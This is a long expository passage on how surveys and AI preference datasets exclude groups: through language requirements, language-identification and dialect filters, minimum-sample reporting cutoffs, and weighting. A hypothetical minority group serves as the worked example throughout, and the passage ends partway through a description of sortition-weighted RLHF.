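Some people are never invited to take part in surveys. Pew's target population excludes people in institutions, such as prisons and nursing homes. The population figures it uses for weighting exclude them too, so comparing the sample with those figures would not reveal their absence. Afrobarometer interviews only citizens, which leaves out refugees from other countries. People displaced within their own country may be eligible, but a survey that selects households by address will miss those who have fled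 their homes and live in a camp or with relatives.

War can remove whole regions from a survey because interviewers cannot safely visit homes there. The sample then represents only the safer parts of the country, where people may think differently about the war and other issues. Governments can also refuse permission for a survey or for particular questions. North Korea has never taken part in the World Values Survey, and GlobalOpinionQA has no answers from its roughly 26 million people.

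## Checking language requirements and language filters

Language can exclude people from a value dataset even when recruiters can reach them. The builders may accept only people who can read the instructions, or an analyst may later set aside answers in less common languages. If the dataset includes free text, such as prompts, comments or social media posts, the builders may also run software that deletes text it cannot assign to a language or rates as low quality. These last two steps remove answers people have already given, so a builder who keeps the removed material can check whose it was.

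### Requiring participants to read a particular language

Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in addition to the 3,603 who rated answers for Community Alignment. The two projects had different language rules. For the survey, the polling firm YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of the same five countries, matching each sample to the national population by age, gender, education and region. Each person chose among four replies to each of 20 everyday prompts. Professional translators produced French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi versions, and people in India could choose Hindi or English.

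For most prompts, the replies ranged from traditional to secular values, or from an emphasis on security to one on self-expression. People within each country disagreed widely, but the overall patterns were similar across the five countries. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, almost all their answers fell on the secular and self-expressive side. The range of the models' answers covered only 41% of the participants' preferences.

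One of the four replies was the standard answer from Meta's Llama model, which Americans chose 61% of the time and Indians 35%. Some models gave more traditional answers in Hindi than in English, so ratings of English answers may not reflect what Hindi speakers think of the answers they receive.

People can choose only among the replies they are offered, so translation alone does not solve the problem. If no one is offered the faith-affirming reply to the grieving user, group M's preference for it cannot appear in the data, however many of its members take part. When a model wrote four replies independently, on average only 15% of the sets included a traditional one. Asking a model to write all four together, with diverse values, raised the figure to 60%, and Zhang and colleagues used this method for Community Alignment.

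They also tested whether the variety of replies affects training. An AI judge picked the most traditional reply in each set, and a small Llama model learned from its choices. When compared with its untrained version, the trained model gave the more traditional answer 56% of the time with PRISM's original replies and 81% of the time with more varied ones, where 50% would mean no change.

Unlike the survey, Community Alignment required Indian participants to know English. Its builders had reason to want explanations that their auditors could read. Raters first completed ten training tasks, some with only one relevant reply, to catch people who were not reading. Auditors reviewed samples of the explanations, and the team removed more than 350 raters who repeatedly failed its checks.

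The English requirement probably made the raters less representative. About 82% of the Indian raters had completed a degree or gone on to graduate study. Crowdworkers tend to be well educated anyway, but Zhang and colleagues say the requirement may have made it harder to recruit people with less education outside English-speaking countries. Auditors could do the same check without requiring raters to know English if they read Hindi or used machine translations of the explanations.

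Neither project covers everyone in the five countries. About 26% of the Indian raters were Dravidian, a category associated with languages such as Tamil and Telugu, but they had to work in Hindi or English. Someone who reads only Tamil could not take part in either project. Outside India, Community Alignment accepted only native speakers of each country's main language, so it excluded, for example, a Spanish-speaking immigrant to the United States who learned English as an adult.

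Each additional language costs money. The survey's 60 prompts and their replies come to 300 short texts per language. Community Alignment had 1,146 prepared prompts, plus replies that a model generated during the task. A builder with a limited budget could first translate the instructions and a small common set of prompts. This would at least show whether people who need the translation answer differently from everyone else.

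### Keeping only each country's commonest language

Analysts who filter survey data by language can exclude people who have already taken part. The Global Preference Survey asked 80,337 people in 76 countries about patience, trust, altruism, risk-taking, and how they respond to kind or unfair treatment. In a 2026 simulation of this survey, researchers described each respondent to eight language models and compared the models' answers with the person's own. The researchers kept only people interviewed in the most common survey language of their country, about 90% of the original sample.

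They also left out Morocco because their translation service did not support Moroccan Arabic and earlier research had found that some models handled it unreliably. They left out Cambodia because an older model gave too many unusable answers for that country in a pilot.

The missing tenth of the sample came disproportionately from certain countries. Of the 74 remaining countries, 47 lost five respondents or fewer, but the final dataset contained only 29% of the original respondents in Rwanda, 32% in South Africa, 41% in the Philippines and 50% in India. The 11 countries in sub-Saharan Africa together lost 41% of their respondents, while the other 63 lost 8%. These losses also include people for whom at least one model gave no usable answer.

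Within a country, language often correlates with region, ethnicity, religion or schooling. The final dataset kept 68% of respondents in Estonia. Most of the 32% it dropped were probably Russian speakers, since Estonian and Russian are the country's two main languages. If the dropped respondents differed from those kept by 10 percentage points on a question, Estonia's average would be off by 3.2 points under the coverage formula.

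Restricting the languages simplified the simulation, but it excluded people who had already been interviewed. Including them would require more translation and computing but no new fieldwork. Without them, the simulation cannot show whether the models predict the answers of minority-language speakers as accurately as those of majority-language speakers.

### The languages of Chatbot Arena

One language can also dominate a dataset because of who uses the site that produces it. On Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the one they prefer. The 600 conversations in the September 2026 audit *Whose Facts Count?* came from this site. English accounted for about three-quarters of them, compared with about a quarter of internet users. Hindi and Indonesian, like Arabic, had only one conversation each, while a sample that matched internet users would have about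 29 in Hindi and 26 in Indonesian. Chinese had 11 conversations instead of about 116.

The figures for individual languages are imprecise. Even if the 600 conversations were a simple random sample, finding one in Hindi would be compatible with a true share of up to about 0.9%. But the auditors stratified the sample, dividing the conversations into groups and drawing from each, and they do not name the groups. If they over-sampled some groups, the percentages would not match those in the full collection. They also counted conversations, not people, and one visitor can start many.

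The collection is also a few years old, and estimates of the languages internet users speak are disputed. The auditors think other estimates would change the size of the gaps but not the pattern, which is plausible for a 50-point gap in English. The counts for smaller languages depend more on the software that labelled each conversation. The software assigned 103 of the 600 conversations to languages that the audit groups as "Other", and it could have mislabelled Hindi typed in Latin letters.

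### How software identifies a language

A language identifier is a program that estimates which language a text is in. The most common kind looks at short sequences of letters and gives each language a score s, which is higher when the sequences are more typical of that language. It then turns the scores into confidence values that add up to 1:

confidence in a language = e^s for that language ÷ sum of e^s for all languages

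Suppose a post in a Scottish dialect of English scores 2.0 for English, 1.6 for Scots and 0.5 for Dutch, the only three languages the program knows:

confidence in English = 7.39 ÷ (7.39 + 4.95 + 1.65) ≈ 0.53

An English dataset that keeps texts with a confidence of at least 0.5 would include the post, but one with a cutoff of 0.65 would exclude it. A Scots dataset would also exclude the post, because the identifier labels it as English. The identifier can never choose a language it does not cover, so it deletes texts in that language or assigns them to another one.

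Web datasets have used a range of cutoffs. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) notes that two widely used multilingual collections each applied one cutoff to every language, 0.5 in one and 0.7 in the other. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) describes a Portuguese collection that used 0.65 with one identifier and then 0.87 with another.

A single cutoff treats languages unequally, because an identifier is less confident about a language that closely resembles another. Penedo and colleagues trained models on text selected with different cutoffs. Arabic and Russian did best with cutoffs above 0.8, but Swahili did best at around 0.3, and even that removed almost 65% of the text labelled Swahili. They therefore set a separate cutoff for each language:

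cutoff = median confidence − one standard deviation, but never below 0.3 or above 0.9

A language with a median of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.10 gets a cutoff of 0.85, and one with a median of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.25 gets 0.35. This is fairer to languages that are hard to identify. But the formula sets one cutoff for the whole language, so a dialect can still fall below it.

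Text that mixes languages has a similar problem, because the filter's confidence is split between the languages. Some dataset builders remove mixed text deliberately. The Indian project behind *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model* (2025) separated documents by language "with high confidence" to avoid it. *PashtoCorp* (2026) describes a simpler rule, which discards a document if less than 70% of it is in Pashto script. Many bilingual people mix languages in ordinary conversation. If members of M write comments partly in the national language and partly in their own, such a rule could delete the words of people who had passed the reading requirement.

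### Testing identifiers on web text

Language identifiers perform much better on clean text than on the web. Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026), in *CommonLID*, asked volunteers, mostly language researchers, to label web text in languages they knew. The result was 373,230 lines in 109 languages, on which the team tested eight identifiers. They measured each program's F1 score, which combines precision, the share of lines given a label that really are in that language, with recall, the share of lines in the language that the program finds:

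F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A program called GlotLID had the highest average score across all 109 languages, 60.4 out of 100. It scored 94.2 on a test made of professionally translated sentences. Some of the difference arises because the tests cover different languages, and GlotLID does not support 13 of the 109. But even on the 96 it supports, it scored only 68.6.

Language identifiers may perform even worse on the web as a whole. Volunteers mostly saw pages that an existing identifier had assigned to their language, because searching random pages for a rare language would have taken too long. Some volunteers had few documents to label because the tools had found little text in their languages.

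The team's own cleaning shows how a filter for one language can remove text in another. They used a language identifier to delete stray English lines, but it misclassified too many lines in Nigerian Pidgin, Shona, Southern Sotho, Irish and Scottish Gaelic as English. They therefore exempted all five languages.

Many small languages have little training text besides the Bible and other religious writing. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues report that GlotLID tends to select religious text when it sorts web pages. For a dataset of values, this bias could be worse than losing text at random. If M's language were one of these, a builder might find plenty of scripture and few everyday conversations, and conclude that M is more religious than it is.

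### Filters and African American English

African American English, which many but not all African Americans speak, is the best-documented case of a dialect removed by filters. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, collected 830,000 tweets associated with African American demographics and found that language tools handled them poorly. They warned that analyses of opinion on social media could omit dialect speakers altogether. One reason was that language identifiers mistook African Americans' tweets for non-English more often than white people's, as Blodgett and O'Connor (2017) reported in *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing*.

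In 2021, Dodge and colleagues found a similar problem in C4, a large collection of web text. Its builders had deleted pages containing terms on a block list, which disproportionately removed African American English. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) reports that the block list cut the number of documents a classifier labelled as African American English from 447,032 to 280,604, a fall of 37%, while the whole collection shrank by about 8%.

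Deas and colleagues also tested 16 newer filters for language, offensive content or quality. They compared each filter's scores for web texts labelled as African American English with its scores for texts labelled as the English associated with white Americans. Thirteen were more likely to remove the African American English texts. Two of the three exceptions had used Wikipedia as a model of good writing, which is surprising because Wikipedia contains mostly standard English.

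These comparisons depend on a classifier that is often wrong. Three native speakers checked C4 texts that it had labelled as African American English. They found features of the dialect in only 23% of the texts with the highest confidence scores and 45% of those with the lowest. Many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers' names. A filter should remove such lists, so the figures of 37% and 13 out of 16 do not measure how much writing by dialect speakers is lost.

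*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing versions of the same text in African American and standard English. In 93% of pairs, the African American English version was on average harder for language models to predict. Some quality filters delete text that is hard for a model to predict, so they would probably delete more African American English than standard English with the same meaning. However, Yang did not test any filters.

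A corpus can lose more text from some countries than from others for reasons other than how a filter treats dialect. *DiaLLM* (2026) reports that cleaning a corpus of English from around the world left all of the British and Nigerian text, but only 38% of the Canadian and 34% of the Ugandan. The paper attributes the differences to formatting, transcription quality and missing material.

Quality filters can also work across languages. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) describes filters adapted from English ones that did as well as filters built for other languages, without favouring English. But their scores shifted for languages missing from their training data, so a single cutoff for all languages could remove more good text in one language than in another. Ranking texts within each language and keeping the same share from each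 language would avoid this.

### Checking what a filter removes

Builders have a good reason to filter text labelled as a small language, because most of it can be mislabelled even when the identifier rarely makes mistakes. Suppose a collection has a million pages, of which 100 are in M's language. An identifier finds 90 of them, but it also gives M's label to 0.1% of the other pages, or about 1,000. Only 90 of the 1,090 labelled pages, or 8%, are in M's language. The 0.1% rate is roughly GlotLID's average false-positive rate on the 76 languages that most of the tested identifiers share.

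A stricter cutoff might remove 95% of the wrong pages and half of the right ones. Of the 95 pages left, 45 would be in M's language. This raises the share to 47%, but more than half of M's original 100 pages are gone. A model trained on the cleaner collection may well perform better. Penedo and colleagues found that filtering generally improved their models' results on tests of knowledge, reading and reasoning, though those tests do not measure whose opinions remain in the text.

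Spam filters involve a similar trade-off, since a minimum length removes menus and advertisements with little computation but also removes short comments by real people. In *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), a 50-word minimum removed 8.65% of documents, and a language cutoff of 0.5 then removed 0.21% of the rest, mostly stray English. The language filter removed so little because about three-quarters of the documents came from a collection that another language identifier had already sorted. Neither percentage includes any Somali text lost in that earlier sorting.

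Someone who knows the language has to read a sample of the deleted text, because counting deletions does not show whether they were mistakes. *TurEngMix* (2026) reports a manual check of software meant to keep posts that mix Turkish and English. Of 100 kept posts, 71 were mixed, and so were 22 of 100 discarded posts. If the software discarded four posts for every one it kept, it would lose 88 mixed posts for every 71 it saved, and reading only the kept posts would not reveal this loss.

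When people sign up to rate chatbot answers, a builder can avoid much of this guesswork by asking which languages and dialects they use. The software can then flag unusual comments for a person to read instead of deleting them. Reading every flagged comment from M's twelve raters would take very little time.

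## Minimum-sample cutoffs: what they protect and whom they remove

Twelve members of group M were recruited and met the language requirement, and the company has their answers. But it publishes nothing about M because it reports results only for groups with at least 100 respondents. This loss is reversible, so the company should know what the cutoff achieves and what information it excludes.

### Why analysts set a minimum

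Small samples produce striking results by chance, and the more groups a report covers, the more of these results it will contain. Suppose a report covers 50 groups with 12 respondents each, and in every group 40% of people really prefer the faith-affirming reply to the grieving user. Each group has about a 6% chance that at least 8 of its 12 respondents choose that reply. About three of the 50 groups would therefore seem to favour it by two to one or more, and the chance of at least one such group is about 95%. Readers are most likely to remember those groups. With 100 respondents per group, an error that large would almost never happen. Pew Research Center says it leaves out small groups because their figures could give readers "a false sense of certainty".

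Cutoffs also protect privacy. If the only three members of M in a small town all give the same answer, anyone who knows they took part can tell from a published "100%" how each of them answered. But this protection is weak. If the company hides M's figure but publishes the national total of 804 votes and everyone else's 795, a reader can subtract to find M's 9 votes. And if a group of 100 passes the cutoff but is unanimous, publishing its result still reveals every member's answer.

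Parker, Talih and Malec (2017), in *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions*, treat precision and confidentiality as separate reasons for a cutoff. Their standards for this US government agency (NCHS) concern precision and apply only to figures that already meet its confidentiality rules. The distinction matters because an analyst can publish a noisy figure with a warning, but a warning does not protect a respondent whose answer has become public.

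### Rules in use

Durmus and colleagues required only one respondent per country for each question in GlobalOpinionQA, which is about the lowest minimum possible. The dataset's surveys usually interview around a thousand people or more per country, so the rule mainly excludes countries where nobody answered the question. It would work badly for small groups, because noise lowers the similarity score. Suppose a country is evenly split between two options and a model gives each option 50%. The model should score 1, but with a single respondent from that country it would score only 0.44 (using base-2 logarithms). It would score about 0.90 on average with 12 respondents and about 0.99 with 1,000. A model could therefore seem to misrepresent M simply because M has few respondents.

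Pew Research Center's usual minimum for reporting on a group is an effective sample size of 100. This is the number of interviews adjusted for the precision lost in weighting, so it is normally smaller than the actual number. At 100, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points. Pew sometimes reports groups with an effective size between 50 and 100, but only with a confidence interval and only if it interviewed at least 100 people. It publishes nothing for smaller groups. The minimum varies between Pew's products. For a set of fact sheets on Asian origin groups, it required 200 respondents before weighting.

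NCHS combines a lower minimum with a check on each figure. In simplified form, the procedure of Parker and colleagues is:

1. Withhold the figure if the actual or effective sample size is below 30.
2. Otherwise, calculate a 95% confidence interval.
3. Withhold the figure if the interval is at least 30 percentage points wide, and publish it if the interval is no more than 5 points wide.
4. For widths in between, withhold the figure if the interval is wider than 130% of the estimate itself.

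A reviewer decides the remaining hard cases, such as a figure of exactly zero. The standards use the Clopper–Pearson interval, which works better for small samples than adding and subtracting two standard errors. If the true share were at the interval's lower end, there would be a 2.5% chance of a result at least as high as the observed one, and if it were at the upper end, a 2.5% chance of one at least as low. For M's 9 out of 12, the interval runs from 43% to 95%.

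M fails the first step, but even a proportional sample of 40 members would pass only on some questions. If 30 of the 40 gave the same answer, the interval would be just under 29 points wide and NCHS's rules would allow publication. If only 20 did, the interval would be about 32 points wide and the figure would have to be withheld. An evenly split group needs nearly 50 respondents for its figure to be published.

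The fourth step can lead to odd results for rare answers. Parker and colleagues cite a health survey in which an estimated 2.0% of Black children aged 8 to 17 had elevated blood pressure. The interval ran from 0.3% to 6.4%, a width about three times the estimate, so the rules require NCHS to withhold the figure. But the same rules allow NCHS to publish that 98.0% did not have elevated blood pressure, with a footnote that the complementary percentage may be unreliable. For work outside the agency's own publications, NCHS's *Reliability of Estimates* describes the standards as one set of guidelines that analysts may consider.

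Some minimums apply to individuals instead of groups. On Polis, an online platform, people vote agree, disagree or pass on short statements, and software sorts the voters into opinion groups. Anthropic has used it with about 1,000 US adults to draft principles for a language model. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) reports that, except in very small conversations, the results include only people who cast at least seven votes or responded to every statement. The software has little basis for assigning someone who voted only once or twice to a group. But the cutoff of seven is a convention. *Minimum Voting Threshold*, a page from The Computational Democracy Project, the organisation behind Polis, calls it a "magic number" and says the cutoff is sometimes stricter.

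A seven-vote minimum can remove many people. Gelauff examined 119 Polis conversations and found that a quarter of participants cast six votes or fewer in their first session. Only about 8.5% came back for a second. Nearly a third of these participants came from one large German conversation, so the loss in a typical conversation may be different. One organiser asked on the software's discussion forum why 109 people had voted but only 49 were grouped, and was told that participants had to vote at least seven times.

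A vote minimum can shrink a group's share even though it applies to everyone equally. If a quarter of all participants stop before the seventh vote, but half of M's members do because they read the language slowly, M's share falls from 2% to 1.3%. The change is easy to miss because no row disappears from the results. PRISM applied a minimum to the recruitment pool instead, requiring more than one eligible worker per country.

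### The countries the Moral Machine left out

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, compared the 130 countries and territories with at least 100 respondents each. They left out the other 103, or 44% of the places their data came from. In the *Reporting Summary* (Nature Research, 2018) that accompanies the article, they call the cutoff a "rule of thumb" and say they did no power calculation to estimate how many respondents the comparison needed.

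A cutoff was reasonable, because small national samples in this experiment are imprecise. Each session had 13 dilemmas, two of which focused on age, so 100 people completing one session each would make 200 decisions about age. Worldwide, the probability of sparing young characters was 49 percentage points higher than the probability of sparing old ones. For a country with 200 decisions and a similar preference, the standard error of this gap is at least 6 points, and it would be larger if each person's two decisions tended to agree. With 25 people, it would be at least 12 points. But these figures don't show that 100 is the right minimum.

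The cutoff applied only to the comparison of countries. The global averages still include decisions from the other 103 places. Those places had at most 99 respondents each, so together they contributed no more than 10,197 of the 2.3 million participants, or 0.4%, and hardly affect the averages.

Many of the missing places are probably small territories, but small populations cannot be the whole explanation. The standard international list has 249 countries and territories, including the 193 UN member states. If the researchers used this list, 16 places had no participants, so at least 177 member states had some. At most 130 of those passed the cutoff, so at least 47 did not. Some French overseas territories did pass, so more than 47 member states must have been excluded.

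Internet access probably mattered more than population. *Inside the Moral Machine*, an account by members of the team, compares the map of participants to satellite images of the world at night, in which well-connected places are bright. About 3.5 billion people used the internet in 2017, so roughly one user in 1,500 took part. At that rate, a place needed about 150,000 internet users to reach 100 participants. An island territory of 300,000 people could reach that number if most of them were online, while a country of several million could fall short if few people were online or had heard of the site. The site was available in only ten languages, not including Hindi, Indonesian or Swahili, although people could answer from the pictures alone.

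Excluding poorer countries could affect the conclusions. Awad and colleagues found that participants from countries with lower incomes and weaker institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally. Participants from more unequal countries favoured high-status characters more strongly. If the excluded countries are mostly poor, a comparison of the remaining 130 gives too little weight to tolerance of illegal crossing. The data are public, so anyone can list the excluded countries, check their incomes and repeat the analysis with a lower cutoff.

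A lower cutoff would not necessarily show what people in those countries think. The participants chose to visit the site, and Awad and colleagues say their sample is probably close to the "Internet-connected, tech-savvy population". In a country where few people are online, 60 such visitors may have more in common with visitors elsewhere than with other people in that country. Adding the country to the map could then mislead readers into thinking its public had been consulted.

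### How panel size decides who is counted

A fixed cutoff excludes different groups depending on how many people the company recruits. To expect 100 members of a 2% group, the company needs:

100 ÷ 0.02 = 5,000 respondents

With 5,000 respondents, though, the group would miss the cutoff about half the time, because the number of its members in a random sample varies with a standard deviation of about 10. For a 95% chance of reaching 100, the company needs about 5,900 respondents, which raises the expected number to 118.

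| Group's share of the population | Panel size to expect 100 members | Panel size for a 95% chance of at least 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| 5% | 2,000 | 2,400 |
| 2% | 5,000 | 5,900 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 11,700 |
| 0.5% | 20,000 | 23,400 |

These figures assume that everyone is equally likely to take part. Lack of internet access and the language requirement reduce M to only 0.59% of eligible adults. The company would need nearly 17,000 raters to expect 100 members of M, more than three times the number calculated from M's share of the population.

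Pew's surveys show the same effect. Pew Research Center's *The challenges of polling Asian Americans* (2016) estimates that a typical national survey of 1,000 adults will include 54 Asian Americans, a subsample with a margin of error of 13.3 points. Pew's later online panel has about 400 members who identify as Asian American. Pew can report their views when it interviews nearly the whole panel, but not when it interviews only 2,500 people to save effort or money. Even the full panel is too small for some religious groups. Surveys like the one in May 2022, which had 10,188 respondents, typically include just over 50 Muslims and a similar number of Hindus.

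A cutoff of 100 on a panel of 2,000 therefore excludes groups smaller than about 5% of the population. A company would probably find excluding them on that basis hard to defend if it had to state the rule openly.

### When a cutoff reduces error

A cutoff improves an estimate if the figure that replaces it is closer to the truth. Suppose the company uses the pooled average in place of M's own. The error in M's own average comes from having few respondents. If s² is the variance of individual answers and n is the number of respondents, the expected squared error is:

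squared error of the group's own average = s² ÷ n

The pooled average has very little random error, but it describes a different population. If d is the true difference between the group and the pooled figure, then:

squared error of the pooled average = d²

The group's own average is the better estimate when s² ÷ n is smaller than d², which gives:

n > s² ÷ d²

For an evenly split yes/no question, s² is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A group that differs from the pooled figure by 10 percentage points then needs more than 0.25 ÷ 0.1² = 25 respondents.

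| True difference from the pooled figure | Own average is better with more than |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 625 respondents |
| 5 points | 100 respondents |
| 10 points | 25 respondents |
| 20 points | 6 respondents |

A cutoff of 100 is therefore about right for groups that differ from everyone else by 5 points, and a cutoff of 30 for groups that differ by 9. No single cutoff suits every group, and the most distinctive groups lose the most accuracy. If two groups have 99 respondents each, just below the cutoff of 100, their own averages have a typical error of about 5 points. Using the pooled figure instead reduces the error to 2 points for a group that truly differs by 2 points, but increases it to 20 for a group that differs by 20.

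With 12 respondents, M's own average is the better estimate if M's true share differs from the pooled figure by more than about 14 points. M's average is 75% and the pooled figure is 40.2%, a difference of 35 points. A sample of 12 could easily exaggerate the difference, but even if M's true share were 60%, its own average would still be the better choice, with a typical error of 14 points compared with 20 for the pooled figure.

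This calculation treats the twelve as a random sample of M, although they are all online and can read the instructions. If such people differ from M as a whole by b, the squared error of M's own average becomes s² ÷ n + b². Suppose M's true share is 60% and b is 10 points. The typical error then rises from 14 to 17 points, still slightly below the pooled figure's error. If b were 15 points, it would be slightly above. Recruiting more respondents the same way would reduce s² ÷ n but not b².

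The best choice also varies by question. M may differ from everyone else by 30 points on religion and by 1 point on whether a chatbot should use bullet points, but a cutoff based only on the number of respondents treats both questions the same way. The analyst doesn't know the true differences, and keeping a group's own average only when it looks unusual would favour results that are unusual by chance. Shrinkage instead uses a value between the two averages.

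### What users receive when a group is left out

A company can fairly defend dropping a group from a published table as neutral, since it then makes no claim about that group. When Pew leaves out Hindus, it does not suggest that Hindus agree with the national average, and readers can see that the row is missing.

A chatbot cannot leave a blank in the same way, because it has to give some reply when a member of M writes about a bereavement. A model trained on the whole panel will lean towards the secular reply that most raters preferred. In effect, the company has estimated M's preference as 40.2%. That may be the best available guess for a group that resembles everyone else, but the company should compare its likely error with that of the alternative.

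Dropping a group can also make a model look better. Suppose a company averages a model's similarity scores over ten groups, and the model scores 0.80 for nine of them and 0.50 for M. The average is 0.77 with M and 0.80 without it. Some of M's low score may be due to noise, since even a perfect model would score below 1 when compared with only twelve people. The company can estimate how much by calculating what a perfect model would score with the same number of respondents. If it removes M instead, people who see only the average won't know there was a low score to investigate.

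### Alternatives to dropping a group

The simplest alternative is to publish the figure with its confidence interval. M's interval of 43% to 95% is too wide to show whether most members prefer the faith-affirming reply. But it lies just above the pooled figure of 40.2%, which suggests that M differs from the rest of the panel and that the company should interview more of M's members. This evidence would be weaker if an analyst had searched 50 groups and picked M because it stood out. Parker and colleagues allow NCHS to publish an important figure that fails the standards if analysts assess each figure in the report individually and mark the failing one as unreliable in a note.

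Analysts can also combine several surveys. Pew reported Asian Americans' use of technology by averaging four surveys from 2015 that asked the same question. Four panels with twelve members of M each would provide 48 respondents and reduce the standard error from 12.5 points to about 6. The panels must recruit different people, since asking the same twelve again adds much less information. Combining surveys also repeats any exclusion they share. Pew offered its four surveys only in English and Spanish, so the combined result covered only English-speaking Asian Americans. At the time, 38% of Asian American adults spoke English less than very well.

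Combining similar groups also increases the sample, and Parker and colleagues recommend considering both approaches when planning a report. Pew could combine all non-Christian faiths, since their followers make up about 5% of its respondents, but it says a category containing Hindus, Unitarians and Yoruba would rarely be informative.

If a figure is too noisy or sensitive to publish, the company can withhold it but keep the answers. Pew does this with Asian Americans, whose responses count towards its national figures even when it does not report them separately. For a value dataset, this means marking M's twelve raters as below the cutoff instead of deleting their rows, so that another analyst can combine the rows with later data or use them in a statistical model. Polis similarly lets analysts change its seven-vote minimum in their own calculations and include people who voted only once.

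Keeping the rows also lets the company test the cutoff. It could repeat its analysis with minimums of 30, 50, 100 and 200, and report which groups disappear and which conclusions change at each one. Awad and colleagues ran similar tests on two of their other rules, and found that leaving out unfinished sessions or repeat visits made no important difference. They mention no such test in their form for the 100-respondent cutoff, which removed 103 places from the comparison.

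## Weighting the groups that remain

If the company keeps group M's twelve rows, it can correct M's share of the national result by counting each member more than once. The number of times a person counts is a survey weight. In its simplest form, it is a group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample:

weight for M = 0.02 ÷ 0.006 ≈ 3.33

weight for everyone else = 0.98 ÷ 0.994 ≈ 0.99

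A member of M therefore counts about 3.4 times as much as any other rater, and the twelve members together count as 40 people. National support for the faith-affirming reply to the grieving user becomes:

0.02 × 75% + 0.98 × 40.0% = 40.7%

This is half a point above the unweighted 40.2%. The company would have got the same result if all 40 members had taken part and 75% of them had preferred that reply. Weighting does not change the estimate for M itself, because nine out of twelve is 75% whether each person counts once or 3.33 times, and the standard error of that estimate is still 12.5 points.

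### Matching several totals at once

A panel usually differs from the population in several ways. Suppose 1,200 of the 2,000 raters are graduates, including nine of M's twelve, but only 30% of the country's adults are. The census may publish the number of graduates and the size of M without publishing the number of graduates in M. Raking, the standard method at Pew Research Center and many other polling organisations, needs only the separate totals:

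1. Adjust the weights for group membership. M now has the right share, but 60% of the weighted panel are graduates.
2. Multiply the graduates' weights by about 0.50 and everyone else's by about 1.76. Education now matches the census, but M's share has slipped to 1.6%.
3. Multiply the weights of M's members by about 1.23 to bring M back to 2%, which slightly disturbs the education totals.
4. Repeat until both sets of totals match. In this case, one more round is almost enough.

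M's nine graduates each get a weight of about 2.0 and its three non-graduates each get about 7.2, so those three people now account for more than half of M's result. If they are the three who chose the secular reply, M's support for the faith-affirming reply is 46%. If three graduates chose the secular reply instead, support for the faith-affirming reply is 85%.

Raking also leaves M with 46% graduates, a figure that comes from the sample and the two totals rather than from a count of M. If only 10% of M's members have degrees, the weights are badly wrong for M even though both totals match the census.

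Weights correct only for the characteristics an analyst includes. Pew cites two studies of opt-in online samples in which weighting by demographics often barely reduced the bias and sometimes increased it. In Pew's own earlier comparison of nine such samples, the one with the lowest average bias was also adjusted for internet use, voter registration, party and ideology. For a dataset of values, religious attendance may matter more than age, but the company can weight by it only if it asked the raters about their attendance and has a reliable figure for the population.

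### The cost in precision

Unequal weights make a sample less informative, because the result depends more heavily on a few people. The statistician Leslie Kish devised the usual measure of this loss, which *weightflow* (2026), a description of survey-weighting software, gives in terms of the weights:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights)

With the simple weights for M and everyone else, the panel of 2,000 has an effective size of about 1,936. Raking on education as well lowers this to about 1,400. M's own effective size is 12 under the simple weights, which count all its members equally, and about 8 after raking. The standard error of M's estimate rises from 12.5 to about 15 points.

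Having too few members of a group reduces precision much more than having too many. If the company had recruited 28 too many members of M instead of 28 too few, weighting them back down to 2% would have reduced precision by as much as losing only 12 raters, compared with 64.

The loss of precision can be severe in a global survey. *The Global Representativeness Index* (Hadfield and Konya, 2026) examines Global Dialogues, an online survey about AI with about 1,075 respondents per wave. Weighting a typical wave to match the world's population by country, sex and age leaves it about as precise as a random sample of 350 people. Hadfield and Konya give a figure of 189 because they also exclude respondents they could not match to a population category, who by their formula make up roughly half the sample. When they weighted by country and by urban or rural residence, the figure was 96, mainly because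 the survey reached so few rural people.

For a group with no respondents, the weight formula would divide by zero, so the analyst has to leave the group out or merge it with another. Other respondents' weights then increase to cover its share of the population. Dropping a group can make the panel look better. If the company deletes M and gives the other 1,988 raters equal weights, the effective sample size rises from 1,936 to 1,988.

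### Why the total hides a missing group

Removing a group changes the national average by the group's population share multiplied by its difference from everyone else. If M differs from everyone else by 25 percentage points:

change in the national average = 0.02 × 25 = 0.5 points

The standard error of the national average is about 1.1 points, so nobody could distinguish this change from sampling error. Even if every member of M chose the faith-affirming reply and only 40% of everyone else did, removing M would change the average by 1.2 points. A national figure that agrees with a trusted survey is therefore almost no evidence that M is in the data or correctly weighted.

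Measures of a sample's overall balance can also hide M's absence. Hadfield and Konya's index adds up the differences between each group's sample share and population share, halves the sum and subtracts it from 1. If the only two groups are M and everyone else, a panel with no members of M scores 0.98, and Hadfield and Konya label any score of 0.8 or above "excellent". They also propose a score for the share of groups with at least one respondent. This score would fall from 100% to 50% if M were missing, so it gives a much better warning.

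### Training on a panel chosen by lottery

A company can train on a smaller group of raters that matches the population instead of weighting everyone. Citizens' assemblies choose their members in a similar way, by drawing lots among volunteers subject to quotas, a method called sortition. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, applied this to chatbot training using 1,394 raters from PRISM and called their method Democratic Preference Optimization.

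They set quotas to match US adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. Each category's share of the panel could differ from its target by up to 10% of that target, so a category with 50% of the population could have between 45% and 55% of the seats. The largest panel that could meet all the quotas had 145 members. An algorithm then assigned each possible panel a probability of being drawn. It made the lowest individual chance of selection as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on.

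In the hard version, Sana and colleagues drew one panel and trained only on its members' preferences. In the soft version, they kept all the raters and weighted each by their chance of selection. If p is that chance and L is the model's average error on a rater's comparisons, the soft version minimises:

sum of (p × L) over all raters ÷ 145

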